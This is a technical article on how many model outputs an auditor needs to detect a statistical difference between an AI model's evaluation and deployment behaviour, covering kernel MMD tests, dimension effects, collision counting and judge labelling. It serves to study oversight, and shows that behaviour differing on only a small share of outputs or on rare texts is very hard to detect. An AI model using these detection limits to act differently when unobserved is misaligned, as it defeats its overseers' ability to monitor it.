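Often most deployment outputs are just like evaluation outputs and only some are not. Suppose that a share ρ of deployment outputs comes from another distribution R and the rest from P, so that Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρR. Averages of feature vectors combine in the same proportions:

μ_Q = (1 − ρ)μ_P + ρμ_R

Subtracting this from μ_P leaves ρ(μ_P − μ_R), and taking lengths gives the mixture rule:

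MMD(P, Q) = ρ × MMD(P, R)

The running example fits this form. The deployment refusal rate rises from 10% to 15% if one output in 18 comes from a distribution R that always refuses. MMD(P, R) is then 0.9 × √2, or 1.273, and multiplying it by R's 1/18 share gives an MMD of 0.071 between P and the deployment distribution.

Since n grows as 1/Δ², it grows as 1/ρ² for a given P and R. Halving the share to one in 36 lowers the refusal rate to 12.5% and raises the requirement from 683 to about 2,500 outputs per side. A share of 1% lowers the rate to 10.9% and raises the requirement to about 18,100. Making R more extreme helps only to a limited extent, because with scores between 0 and 1 the MMD between any two distributions is at most √2. If one output in 1,000 differs, MMD(P, Q) is therefore at most 0.0014.

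The ρ in 1/ρ² is squared because the auditor has to detect the change against the background variation in P. A rise in refusals from 0% to 0.1% has the same MMD as a rise from 10% to 10.1%, but detecting it takes about 7,900 outputs per side instead of 1.42 million. It takes fewer because six refusals in deployment and none in evaluation are enough to give a p-value below 0.05. The minimax rate describes the hardest pair at a given MMD, and other pairs can need far fewer samples. A later section covers behaviours that appear only on rare inputs.

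### Why freedom from dimension is partly an illusion

The formulas contain Δ but not the dimension, but for a difference of a given size in total variation, Δ can depend on the dimension. The review *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) gives a related warning that even when the rate in a bound for kernel averages doesn't involve the dimension, the constant can depend on it and make the bound arbitrarily large.

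Suppose P's outputs are vectors of d independent standard normal numbers, and Q is identical except that the first number has mean 1. The total variation distance between them is 0.38 for every d, because the other numbers have the same distribution in both. If the auditor uses a Gaussian kernel with σ² = 2d, which keeps σ close to the typical distance between two outputs, the MMD is about 0.055 with 100 dimensions and 0.0055 with 10,000.

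Because Δ falls tenfold, 1/Δ² rises a hundredfold. The number of outputs the permutation test needs grows by less than that, because the spread of T under the null hypothesis also shrinks, which lowers the threshold. By a normal approximation, the test needs about 80 outputs per side with 100 dimensions and about 710 with 10,000. An auditor who knew to look only at the first number would need 16 in either case.

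*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) argues that comparisons across dimensions should use examples of this kind, in which the KL divergence stays constant. If every added coordinate also has a shifted mean, the divergence grows and the task gets easier, so a test may seem to work well in high dimensions. Gretton and colleagues report a Gaussian example in which performance improved as the dimension rose. The 2014 paper held the divergence constant and found that the power of kernel tests fell with dimension across a variety of examples. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022) describes this known decline as polynomial in the dimension. In simulations, *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) also found that power fell with dimension, but more slowly for tests that combine several kernels.

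The 1/Δ² rule can also overstate the number of samples needed even when the dimension doesn't change. For the earlier pool of 10,000 outputs drawn from P, whose MMD from P is around 0.01, the rule gives a sample size of order 10,000. But if P almost never produces the same output twice, an auditor could detect the difference by looking for duplicates. Among 200 outputs drawn from the pool, at least two are identical with probability 86%.

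## How many samples are needed when the gap is not measured by the kernel?

The 1/Δ² rule covers every difference whose MMD is at least Δ, but a large difference can have a tiny MMD. An auditor may therefore prefer a measure that doesn't depend on the kernel, and then ask how many outputs any test needs. For outputs represented as vectors, that number depends on how smoothly the difference varies, and it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Text embeddings, for example, are vectors that a model computes so that similar texts get nearby vectors, and they commonly have 768 dimensions.

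### Smoothness and the minimax rate

Suppose evaluation outputs have density p and deployment outputs have density q, both on vectors with d coordinates between 0 and 1. The L2 distance ε between the densities is the square root of the integral of (p − q)². If p is uniform, and q is 10% higher than p on one half of the unit cube and 10% lower on the other, then ε is 0.1 and the total variation distance is 0.05, as in the refusal example. Doubling every coordinate divides the L2 distance by 2 to the power d/2, so an L2 distance of 0.1 in 768 dimensions can't be interpreted until the auditor fixes the scale of the coordinates.

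The difference p − q can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A function belongs to a Sobolev ball if the squared amplitudes of its waves, each multiplied by the wave's frequency to the power 2s, add up to no more than a fixed bound. This limits high-frequency waves the most. The number s is the smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives the function must have. With s = 1, the bound limits how steep p − q can be on average, and with s = 2, it limits how sharply p − q can bend.

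Li and Yuan (2019), in *On the Optimality of Gaussian Kernel Based Nonparametric Tests against Smooth Alternatives*, prove that the minimax separation rate for densities in a Sobolev ball is n^(−2s/(4s+d)) in L2 distance. Setting this equal to ε and solving for n gives

n ≈ (1/ε)^((4s+d)/(2s)) = (1/ε)^(2 + d/(2s))

For s = 2 the exponent is 2 + d/4:

| Dimensions d | Outputs for ε = 0.1, up to a constant | Factor if the gap halves |
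|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 180 | 4.8 |
| 10 | about 32,000 | 23 |
| 768 | 10¹⁹⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁵⁸ |

The middle column leaves out a constant that depends on s, d and the budget, so 10¹⁹⁴ is not an estimate of the number of outputs needed. The last column doesn't depend on that constant, and its values are still discouraging. Smoother densities need fewer outputs, but s has to grow in proportion to d to keep the requirement from rising. In 768 dimensions, s must be 192 to reduce the requirement to 1/ε⁴, or 10,000 outputs for a gap of 0.1.

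### Where the dimension enters

*Remember the Curse of Dimensionality* (Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama, 2016) shows that a simple test reaches this rate for a closely related class of smooth densities. The test divides the cube into equal cells, counts the evaluation outputs and the deployment outputs in each cell, and adds up the squared differences between the two counts.

The cells must be narrow enough that the difference doesn't average out within them. The smoothness limit allows a wave of size ε to have a frequency of up to about (1/ε)^(1/s), so cells of width ε^(1/s) are narrow enough. In d dimensions, that makes K = (1/ε)^(d/s) cells. With s = 2 and ε = 0.1, K is about three in one dimension, 100,000 in ten, and 10³⁸⁴ in 768.

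Two outputs are informative about an unknown difference only if they land in the same cell. With n outputs per side there are about n²/K such matches, and the difference between P and Q shifts their number by a fraction of about ε². Chance moves it by about the square root of n²/K. The shift stands out when

ε² n²/K > n/√K, or n > √K/ε²

Substituting K = (1/ε)^(d/s) gives the minimax rate. Detecting a gap of size ε usually takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, and not knowing where the distributions differ multiplies that number by √K.

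No test can avoid this second sample requirement. Arias-Castro and colleagues extend a lower bound that the statistician Yuri Ingster proved in one dimension. The standard argument for this type of bound uses many small bumps. Suppose P is uniform and the auditor knows it. Q adds a bump to every cell, raising the density on one side and lowering it equally on the other, and a coin toss for each cell decides which side goes up. The bumps are typically ε high, and the smoothness constraint allows them to be as narrow as about ε^(1/s), so there are again about K of them.

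Averaged over the coin tosses, each output of Q is uniform. An output that is alone in its cell therefore carries no information, and only outputs that share a cell do. Working this through gives, for every test,

α + β ≥ 1 − ½ √(exp(n²ε⁴/(2K)) − 1)

where β is the miss probability averaged over the coin tosses. If n is below 1.18 √K/ε², the two error probabilities add up to at least one half. For K = 100,000 and ε = 0.1, this happens below about 37,000 outputs.

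The same formula shows why no test has uniform power without a smoothness assumption. Only that assumption limits how narrow the bumps can be, so without it we can choose K after the auditor has chosen n. Suppose an auditor has a million outputs and ε is 0.1. With 7.2 billion bumps, even in one dimension, a test at the 5% level has average power of at most about 9%, and more bumps lower this limit towards 5%.

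An auditor who knew the pattern of bumps could count the outputs on the raised sides, and would need on the order of 1/ε² outputs in any dimension. Many papers that report a rate of 1/√n for general-purpose tests consider this kind of difference, whose shape stays fixed as its size shrinks. Arias-Castro and colleagues find such "directional" alternatives hard to motivate when both distributions are unknown, because nothing in practice keeps the shape fixed while the sample grows. Choi and Kim similarly distinguish pointwise consistency, where power approaches 1 for each fixed pair of distributions, from the stronger uniform consistency.

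The objection is right about guarantees. The table lists how many outputs a test needs to be sure of catching every smooth difference of size ε. But a real change in a model's behaviour needn't look like billions of random bumps. If a model starts adding warnings to its replies, many embeddings may move in roughly the same direction, and a test can detect that with far fewer outputs.

Arias-Castro and colleagues also give a more visual argument, that nearly all of a high-dimensional cube lies near its surface. In 768 dimensions, fewer than one in five million uniformly distributed outputs lie at least 0.01 away from every face. A sample of ordinary size has no outputs in this inner region, so no test can detect a difference confined to it. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because two bounded densities that differ only there are also very close in total variation. The bumps are a stronger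 argument because they cover the whole cube.

The curse of dimension reduces a test's power but does not raise its false alarm rate. A permutation test, for example, has level α in any dimension. *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics* (Kim and Ramdas, 2020) constructs tests for several problems, with thresholds that come from a normal distribution however fast the dimension grows with n. A rejection is therefore just as trustworthy in high dimensions, but a failure to reject may be very weak evidence that the two distributions are the same.

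### Why a fixed kernel misses the rate

MMD² gives less weight to the finer components of a difference. For a kernel that depends only on x − y, the components are the waves that make up p − q, and the weight on a wave of frequency ω is the kernel's spectral density at ω. For the Gaussian kernel, this weight is proportional to exp(−σ²ω²/2), so it falls very fast as the waves get finer.

Suppose P is a standard normal distribution in one dimension, and Q has P's density multiplied by 1 + 0.157 sin(ωx). The total variation distance between them is 0.05 and the L2 distance is about 0.06, whether ω is 3 or 6. But with a Gaussian kernel of width σ = 1, MMD² is about 8,100 times smaller at ω = 6 than at ω = 3. By a rough calculation, the permutation test needs about 9,000 outputs from each distribution to detect the difference with 80% power at ω = 3, and about 50 million at ω = 6. Reducing σ to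 1/6 would lower the number needed at ω = 6 to about 3,000.

Hagrass, Sriperumbudur and Li (2022), in *Spectral Regularized Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, analyse the same problem for outputs of any kind, including those with no densities or frequencies. They measure the gap by a distance H that is equivalent to the Hellinger distance. For outputs that fall into categories, H² is half the sum of (p − q)²/(p + q) over the categories, where p and q are a category's probabilities in evaluation and deployment. A rise in refusals from 10% to 15% gives H² = 0.0057, and a rise from 0% to 5% gives 0.0256, although the L2 distance is the same in both cases. H gives extra weight to changes in rare outputs, which are easier to detect.

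The weights are now the λₗ from the null distribution of T, the variances of the feature vectors along their principal directions. Smoothness becomes a number θ, defined relative to the kernel: the part of the difference that lies along a direction with weight λ must shrink roughly like λ^θ. The hardest difference of size H sits on the smallest weight that this allows, which is about H^(1/θ). Its MMD² is about that weight times H², or H^(2 + 1/θ). Since an MMD test needs about 1/MMD² outputs,

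n ≈ (1/H)^(2 + 1/θ) for the MMD test

If the weights fall like l^(−b), with b above 1, Hagrass and colleagues show that the best possible test needs only

n ≈ (1/H)^(2 + 1/(2θb))

For θ = ½, b = 2 and H = 0.1, that is about 320 outputs instead of 10,000, again up to constants. If the weights fall exponentially, the best test needs only slightly more than 1/H² outputs. The proofs require θ to be at least ½, unless the kernel's principal directions are bounded functions, in which case θ can be smaller.

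With θ = ½, the MMD test needs on the order of 1/H⁴ outputs. Li and Yuan state a matching result for vectors, with a smallest detectable L2 distance of n^(−1/4) when P is known and the Gaussian kernel's width stays fixed, under regularity conditions. Those conditions must exclude many differences, because if s is below d/4, n^(−1/4) is smaller than the minimax rate and no test could detect every difference of that size in the Sobolev ball. High-frequency ripples are hard for this test to detect because the Gaussian weight falls exponentially in the squared frequency.

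### Two repairs and one condition

Li and Yuan fix this by narrowing the kernel as the sample grows. They shrink its width σ in proportion to n^(−2/(4s+d)), which is also the best cell width for the counting test. MMD² then compares each output only with its close neighbours and, suitably rescaled, estimates the squared L2 distance itself. The resulting test reaches the minimax rate. According to Hagrass and colleagues, Schrab and co-authors extended the result to other kernels of the form k(x − y) and proved it for finite samples as well as in the limit.

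In high dimensions, the auditor can narrow the kernel only slightly as the number of outputs grows. With s = 2, ten times as many outputs allow the auditor to narrow it by 40% in one dimension, 23% in ten, and 0.6% in 768.

Hagrass and colleagues leave the kernel alone and correct its weights, a method called spectral regularisation:

1. Set aside some outputs from each side and use them to estimate the principal directions of the feature vectors and their weights λₗ.
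2. Split the difference between the two average feature vectors into its parts along these directions.
3. Square each part, divide it by λₗ + r, where r is a small positive number, and add up the results.
4. Get the threshold by shuffling labels, as before.

A direction that had weight λₗ in MMD² now has weight λₗ/(λₗ + r), which is close to 1 when λₗ is much larger than r and close to 0 when λₗ is much smaller. Setting r to zero would count every direction equally, but there are infinitely many directions, and their combined noise would hide the difference. The procedure resembles Hotelling's T², a classical test that measures a difference in means relative to the spread of the data. The procedure needs only a kernel, so it also works with kernels that compare texts directly and have no bandwidth to shrink.

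Hagrass and Sriperumbudur show that, for vectors, the two repairs satisfy the same condition. Because of the smoothness budget, most of a difference of size ε lies at frequencies up to about (1/ε)^(1/s). If r is at most a constant times the kernel's spectral density at all of these frequencies, the regularised statistic retains a fixed fraction of ε². For kernels whose spectral density falls polynomially, they prove that the condition is also necessary.

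One way to meet the condition is to shrink the bandwidth σ, which keeps the spectral density nearly constant up to a frequency of about 1/σ. The ordinary MMD test with a shrinking bandwidth is then a special case of spectral regularisation that divides every direction by the same number, so the bandwidth is its only adjustable setting. The alternative is to keep the kernel fixed and let r shrink, which works if the outputs lie in a bounded region and the kernel's spectral density falls polynomially, as it does for the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − y‖).

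It doesn't work for a Gaussian kernel of fixed width, at least in Hagrass and Sriperumbudur's analysis. In the ripple example with σ = 1 and ω = 6, the relevant weight is about 3.5 millionths, so r would have to be about that small. Their proof needs more than about 1/r outputs to estimate the directions, or roughly 300,000, whereas a narrower kernel needs 3,000 in total per side. In general, the smallest detectable gap falls only as a power of log n. For s = 2, detecting a gap half as large would require squaring the number of outputs. They leave open whether a better proof could improve on this.

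| Test for vectors | What shrinks as n grows | Reaches the minimax rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, fixed kernel | nothing | no |
| MMD, narrowing kernel | bandwidth | for every s > 0 |
| Regularised, fixed Laplace kernel | r | if s > d/4 + ½ |
| Regularised, fixed Gaussian kernel | r | not in the current analysis |

The limit on s in the third row comes from step 1, because outputs that the auditor uses to estimate the directions aren't available for the comparison. In ten dimensions the limit is 3. For s = 2 and ε = 0.1, the test with the Laplace kernel is then guaranteed to work with about 316,000 outputs, ignoring logarithms, compared with 32,000 for MMD with a narrowing kernel. Nobody has shown that the larger number is necessary. On present results, narrowing the kernel requires fewer outputs for vectors, and regularisation is most useful where the kernel has no bandwidth to narrow.

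Choi and Kim prove that an MMD test with random Fourier features reaches the same L2 rate in less than quadratic time when the densities are smooth enough.

### The price of not knowing the smoothness

Both repairs require the auditor to know s, which the auditor never does. The usual solution is to run the test at many bandwidths, each twice the last, and to reject if any of the tests detects a difference. Covering the useful range takes on the order of log n bandwidths. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at α, each test is run at a level of about α/log n. The number of outputs needed depends on the level only through its logarithm, so the stricter level adds a term of order log log n.

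Li and Yuan prove that a test which takes the largest standardised MMD over a range of bandwidths detects gaps of order (log log n / n)^(2s/(4s+d)), whatever s is. The number of samples needed therefore grows by a factor of about log log n, up to constants, which is 2.2 at 10,000 outputs and 2.6 at a million. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur get the same factor when they vary both the bandwidth and r, because squaring the number of tests only doubles its logarithm.

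This penalty is small, but Li and Yuan's proof covers only s ≥ d/4, because rougher densities need kernels narrower than any in their range. In ten dimensions that means s of at least 2.5, and in 768 dimensions at least 192. The test by Hagrass and Sriperumbudur still has a guarantee when s is below d/4, but at a slower rate. A later section covers how such combined tests perform in practice.

### Does low intrinsic dimension rescue embeddings?

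A vector with 768 coordinates may have far fewer than 768 ways to vary. For example, a point on a curved sheet in a room has three coordinates, but two numbers are enough to locate it on the sheet, so the sheet's intrinsic dimension is two. If the intrinsic dimension replaces d in the formulas, the requirement for s = 2 and ε = 0.1 is about 1,800 outputs for five intrinsic dimensions, 32,000 for ten, and 10 million for twenty. The requirement can therefore be large even when the intrinsic dimension is well below 768, and is small only when the intrinsic dimension is very low.

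Arias-Castro and colleagues show that the cell-counting test reaches the minimax rate for the intrinsic dimension when P and Q lie on the same low-dimensional surface. A version that combines several cell sizes nearly reaches this rate when the auditor knows neither the smoothness nor the intrinsic dimension.

*Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (Cheng and Xie, 2021) proves a similar result for kernel tests, and again the only dimension that affects the rate is the intrinsic dimension d. The guarantee requires on the order of (1/ε)^(4 + d/s) outputs, the square of the minimax number. For ten intrinsic dimensions, s = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is a billion rather than 32,000. This is an upper bound, so the test may need far fewer. In experiments with images of increasing resolution, the test kept its power as the number of pixels grew. On handwritten digits, a kernel much narrower than the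 median distance between images could perform better than one of that width.

The theorem assumes that P and Q both have densities on the same smooth, bounded surface, that s is at most 2, and that the auditor narrows the kernel at the right rate. The outputs may lie slightly off the surface, but the noise in each coordinate must be less than about the bandwidth divided by the square root of the number of coordinates, or about 1/28 of the bandwidth with 768 coordinates. Because the bandwidth shrinks as n grows, any fixed amount of noise eventually exceeds this limit.

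Cheng and Xie mention features extracted by neural networks as a natural case of data near a surface, but their theorem assumes that the data lie near one. An auditor would have to check whether this holds for the embeddings in question. If evaluation and deployment prompts cover different topics, their outputs might also lie near different surfaces. That would make P and Q easier to tell apart, but the L2 rates would no longer apply.

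Text embeddings violate the smooth theory's assumption that the data have a density on a surface, because there are only countably many texts and their embeddings are separate points. The theory can still be a good approximation while the kernel is much wider than the gaps between the embeddings of possible texts. Once the kernel is narrower than those gaps, the test only checks whether two texts are identical.

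## How many samples do text and other discrete outputs need?

An auditor can avoid embeddings by treating every possible output as a category of its own. This makes smoothness assumptions unnecessary, and the number of outputs that a test needs then depends on the number of categories K instead of the dimension. Computer scientists call this problem closeness testing. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that detecting every total variation distance of at least ε takes, up to a constant,

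n ≈ K^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) or K^(1/2)/ε², whichever is larger

Detecting a gap of 0.1 takes about 3,200 outputs per side with 1,000 categories and about 215,000 with a million, up to a constant factor. Chan and colleagues define the gap as the sum of the absolute differences between category probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance, but this changes only the constant.

### Counting matches

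The simplest test for categories counts collisions, meaning pairs of identical outputs. It is the MMD test with the indicator kernel, rescaled. If C₁ is the number of matching pairs among the evaluation outputs, C₂ the number among the deployment outputs and C₃ the number across the two samples, multiplying T by n(n − 1)/2 gives

Z = C₁ + C₂ − ((n − 1)/n) C₃

Like T, Z measures the squared L2 distance.

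*Kernel-Based Tests for Likelihood-Free Hypothesis Testing* (Gerber, Polyanskiy and colleagues, 2023) uses an example with 100 categories. P gives probability 0.013 to each odd-numbered category and 0.007 to each even-numbered one, and Q does the reverse. The total variation distance is 0.3 and the L2 distance is 0.06. By a normal approximation, the permutation test needs about 215 outputs per side for 80% power. With that many, an auditor expects about 502 matches within the two samples and 421 across them, so Z averages about 83. If P and Q were equal, Z would average zero with a standard deviation of about 30.

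*Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) proves that counting collisions detects an L2 distance of Δ with on the order of √b/Δ² outputs, where b is an upper limit on the probability that two outputs from the same side match. No test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The rate matches the 1/Δ² rule for fixed kernels when b is 1, and is much lower when matches are rare. An earlier version of the test used a fresh set of outputs to count matches between the two sides, which simplified the proof but added enough noise to worsen the known guarantee, so an auditor should use the same outputs for all three counts (one within each side and one between them).

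Collision counting works less well for total variation. A gap of ε that spreads evenly over K categories has an L2 distance of 2ε/√K, so detecting it takes on the order of √b × K/ε² outputs. If all categories are about equally likely, b is about 1/K and the requirement is √K/ε². But if half of all outputs are the same canned refusal, b is at least ¼ and the requirement grows like K/ε², which is also how many outputs it takes to learn the whole distribution. This is because chance variation in the number of refusals changes the number of matches enough to hide differences in the other outputs.

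Chan and colleagues solve this by scaling each category's contribution. If a text appears X times in the evaluation sample and Y times in the deployment sample, it contributes

((X − Y)² − X − Y) / (X + Y)

A text that appears only once contributes 0. A text that appears twice contributes 1 if both copies are on the same side and −1 if they are on opposite sides, so the statistic still counts collisions for rare texts. The division greatly reduces the contribution of common texts. A refusal that appears 500 times in evaluation and 550 times in deployment contributes 1.4 instead of 1,450.

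The published threshold for this statistic contains an unspecified constant. Kim and colleagues prove that an auditor can instead set the threshold by shuffling labels and still reach the optimal rate. Their proof assumes that the sample sizes are random, a standard device that makes the counts of different texts independent.

### Where the two terms come from

The √K/ε² term comes from differences spread over equally likely categories. The random-bump argument from the previous section applies here, with categories in place of cells, even if the auditor knows P.

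The term K^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) comes from not knowing which texts are common. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions (2010)* describes the idea behind the hard examples. P and Q agree exactly on their common texts, which supply most of the matches, and differ only on rare ones. In the version by Chan and colleagues, with a million possible texts and ε = 0.1, P and Q share about 194,000 texts, each with probability 1 in 215,000. The remaining 10% of P is spread over 250,000 texts that Q never produces, each with probability 1 in 2.5 million, and the remaining 10% of Q is spread over a different 250,000.

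Neither sample can reveal the difference by itself, because P and Q have the same list of probabilities attached to different texts. The only evidence of a difference is that rare texts can match within a sample but never across samples. With 20,000 outputs in each sample, an auditor expects 16 matches between rare texts, but Z varies by about 58 because of chance matches between texts that P and Q share.

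In general there are about n²ε²/K informative matches, ignoring constants. If each shared text has probability b, chance matches between shared texts vary by about n√b. An auditor could recognise texts much more common than 1/n, because they would appear many times, and handle them separately. The worst case is therefore b ≈ 1/n, where chance matches vary by about √n. The informative matches stand out when

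n²ε²/K > √n, or n > K^(2/3)/ε^(4/3)

The two terms are equal when K = 1/ε⁴. For ε = 0.1, that means 10,000 categories and 10,000 outputs. With more categories than that, the best test needs fewer outputs than categories, so the auditor never sees most of the categories.

| Categories K | K^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) at ε = 0.1 | √K/ε² at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 464 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,154 | 3,162 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
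| 128,256 | 54,800 | 35,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 215,000 | 100,000 |

The constant is small in easy cases. For a gap of 0.1 spread evenly over 1,000 nearly equally likely categories, the collision test needs about 5,800 outputs per side for 80% power, by a normal approximation. The constants in proven guarantees are far larger. Diakonikolas and colleagues also analyse the easier task of testing whether one distribution is uniform. For the same gap and number of categories, their guarantee holds only from 2.5 million outputs, although about 2,900 should be enough in practice.

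### Whole completions as categories

The row for 128,256 categories corresponds to a single token from a Llama 3 model, so comparing one-token outputs takes on the order of 55,000 outputs per side in the worst case. Each additional token multiplies the number of categories by 128,256 and the number of outputs needed by about 2,500. Two-token outputs therefore take about 140 million per side, and 250-token outputs take about 10⁸⁵³.

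This worst case assumes that the probability spreads over a substantial share of all possible strings, most of which are gibberish. Suppose instead that 1,000 texts account for at least 95% of the outputs in both settings, as might happen with short factual answers. The auditor can then merge all other texts into one category. Their combined probability is at most 0.05 in each setting, so merging them hides at most 0.05 of the total variation distance. If the original distance was 0.1, at least 0.05 remains, and detecting it takes on the order of 12,600 outputs, no matter how many strings are possible.

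Diakonikolas and Kane (2016), in *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions*, give a test that makes this kind of adjustment without a list of common texts. It sorts texts into groups by how often they appear in a preliminary sample, compares P and Q within each group, and ignores the rarest texts if their combined probability is small enough. The number of outputs it needs depends on how Q distributes its probability. When Q is mostly on fairly common texts, the requirement is about S/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where

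S = (Σ q^(2/3))^(3/2)

and q runs over the probabilities of the texts. For a million equally likely texts, S is 1,000. If each text is half as likely as the one before, S is only 2.2.

Long completions need more samples. Suppose a model's 250-token replies to a prompt are fixed except at every tenth token, where it picks one of two equally likely words. That gives 2²⁵, or about 34 million, equally likely replies. For ε = 0.1, Diakonikolas and Kane's result for nearly uniform distributions gives on the order of 580,000 outputs, again ignoring logarithms. If the model has such a choice at every fifth token, there are 2⁵⁰ possible replies and the test needs about 3.4 billion outputs. Repeats are even rarer across many prompts, since two users seldom ask for exactly the same thing. Exact matching is therefore practical for labels, short answers and multiple-choice letters, but rarely for free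 text. String kernels, which a later section covers, count similar texts as partial matches.

### Using extra evaluation outputs

With a fixed kernel, adding evaluation outputs is never worth more than doubling both samples. For categories it can be worth much more, because a large evaluation sample also shows which texts are common. Diakonikolas and Kane use it to split those texts up:

1. Take a batch of up to K evaluation outputs. For each text, let a be one plus the number of times it appears in the batch.
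2. Split the text into a subcategories. Whenever it appears in the remaining outputs, from either side, put it in one of the a subcategories at random.
3. Test whether the two sides differ, using matches within subcategories.

Splitting doesn't change the total variation distance, because the auditor splits both sides in the same way. It does make matches between common texts rarer. With a batch of n₁ outputs, the probability that two evaluation outputs match falls to at most about 1/n₁. The collision count then has much less noise, and the number of deployment outputs needed is, up to a constant,

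n₂ ≈ K/(√n₁ ε²) or √K/ε², whichever is larger

The auditor also needs about n₂ further evaluation outputs for the comparison itself. For a million categories and ε = 0.1, the requirement is:

| Evaluation outputs n₁ | Deployment outputs n₂ |
|---|---|
| 215,000 | 215,000 |
| 500,000 | 141,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 |

A million evaluation outputs thus cut the deployment requirement by a little more than half. More evaluation outputs wouldn't help, because the auditor would need on the order of 100,000 deployment outputs even if they knew P exactly. The saving grows with K, reaching a factor of about 21 with 10¹² categories.

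Bhattacharya and Valiant (2015), in *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples*, had already found this trade-off and proved that no test improves on it by more than a constant. Their own test has a guarantee only for ε above K^(−1/12), which is 0.32 for a million categories, so the figures in the table rely on Diakonikolas and Kane. But Bhattacharya and Valiant's statistic is easier to apply. It extends the one by Chan and colleagues, and scales the counts to allow for the different sample sizes:

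((n₂X − n₁Y)² − n₂²X − n₁²Y) / (X + Y)

They warn that the statistic performs extremely poorly in practice if its denominator is replaced with n₂X + n₁Y, which looks like the natural choice. Their proof sets aside half the data to identify common texts, but they advise against doing this in applications. They also tried the statistic on natural language, using it to judge whether two words are synonyms based on small samples of the word pairs containing each one.

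### Letting a judge merge categories

An auditor can also reduce K by having a judge (a person or another model) sort outputs into a few labels. With 20 labels, detecting a gap of 0.1 takes on the order of 450 outputs per side, instead of 215,000 for a million separate texts. But this is a gap between label frequencies. It is never larger than the gap between the texts, and it can be smaller because an increase in some texts can offset a decrease in others with the same label.

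In this example, using the judge reduces the number of outputs needed as long as the labels preserve more than about a twentieth of the original gap. Labels related to the difference, such as "refusal" when the model has become more cautious, easily preserve that much, but unrelated labels don't. If a gap of 0.1 consists of small random changes to a million equally likely texts, and each label covers 50,000 of them, the gap between label frequencies is only about 0.0004. Detecting that gap takes about 35 million outputs, far more than comparing the texts directly.

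Mistakes by the judge shrink the gap further. If a judge mislabels 10% of outputs at random, refusal rates of 10% and 15% appear as 18% and 22%, and the auditor needs about 1,570 outputs per side instead of 683. It is worse if the judge makes more mistakes on one side than the other, because the label frequencies can then differ even when P = Q.

With few categories, the auditor can also estimate the size of the difference, rather than only test whether there is one. Estimating it is much harder with many categories. Bhattacharya and Valiant cite a result that, with K categories, distinguishing a total variation distance of at most 0.05 from one of at least 0.45 takes on the order of K/log K outputs, even if one distribution is known to be uniform. Under the same condition, distinguishing a distance of zero from one of 0.45 takes only about √K outputs.

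### Estimating the gap from a fixed partition

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a partition to estimate the discrepancy between evaluation and deployment in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. They study AI agents that modify their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying model stays the same. A modification that raises the reward on evaluation tasks may not raise it in deployment if the tasks there are different.

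Their estimator sorts the tasks from each source into K cells, computes the share of tasks in each cell, and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. With n tasks per source, the result is within

√(K/n) + √(2 log(2/δ)/n)

of the true total variation distance between the cell frequencies, with probability at least 1 − δ. The term √(K/n) bounds the average error, and the other term comes from McDiarmid's inequality. For 95% confidence and an error of at most 0.1, this takes about 5,200 tasks per source with 20 cells and about 118,000 with 1,000 cells. The requirement grows in proportion to K, rather than √K, because the auditor has to estimate the share of every cell.

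The estimate also tends to be too high in small samples. With 1,000 tasks per source and 20 equally likely cells, it averages about 0.08 even when the two sources are identical. So an auditor should not treat a positive estimate as evidence of a difference without a test or the error bound.

Since the cells divide tasks, the estimator measures a difference in the model's inputs, not its outputs. Cai and colleagues connect this difference to performance by assuming that an agent's expected reward varies by at most ζ between tasks in the same cell. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's average rewards in evaluation and deployment then differ by at most ζ plus the total variation distance between the cell frequencies. For example, if the distance is 0.05 and ζ is 0.1, an agent that averages 0.80 in evaluation averages at least 0.65 in deployment.

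The guarantee assumes the tasks are i.i.d. draws from each source. For dependent tasks, Cai and colleagues reduce the allowed failure probability δ by the total variation distance between the actual sequence of tasks and an independent one. If that distance is δ or more, the guarantee no longer holds.

Merging cells can require a larger ζ in the assumption about rewards. If one cell contains all coding tasks, evaluation might use easy ones while users bring hard ones. The cell frequencies would match exactly, so ζ would have to be large enough to cover the whole drop in reward. Separate cells for easy and hard tasks would allow a smaller ζ, but each extra cell increases the number of tasks needed to estimate the frequencies.

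## What if nobody knows the right kernel?

A kernel that gives partial credit for similar texts lets an auditor compare free text without waiting for exact repeats. But the kernel determines which differences take a few hundred outputs to detect and which take millions, and the auditor rarely knows in advance how a model's behavior will change in deployment. The auditor can use the outputs to help choose the kernel, as long as this doesn't cause extra false alarms.

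### Kernels for text

The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. If each word is one token, "I can't help" and "I won't help" match at 2 of 3 positions. The kernel has one feature for each combination of a position and a token, so its mean embedding lists how often each token appears at each position. MMD² is then the sum, over positions, of the squared L2 distance between the evaluation and deployment token frequencies. Partial matches are common even between long replies, but the kernel ignores which tokens occur together.

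Suppose a model screens requests and answers in two words:

| Reply | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, proceed | 50% | 0% |
| Unsafe, stop | 50% | 0% |
| Safe, stop | 0% | 50% |
| Unsafe, proceed | 0% | 50% |

The two settings have no reply in common, so the total variation distance is 1. But in both settings the first word is "safe" half the time and the second is "proceed" half the time, so the mean embeddings under the Hamming kernel are identical and the MMD is zero. Even with large samples, the permutation test with this kernel rejects only about 5% of the time. A test with the indicator kernel on whole replies needs only five outputs per side. A relabeling of the ten outputs matches the observed statistic only if it keeps all copies of each reply on one side. At most 4 of the 252 labelings do, so the p-value is never above 0.016.

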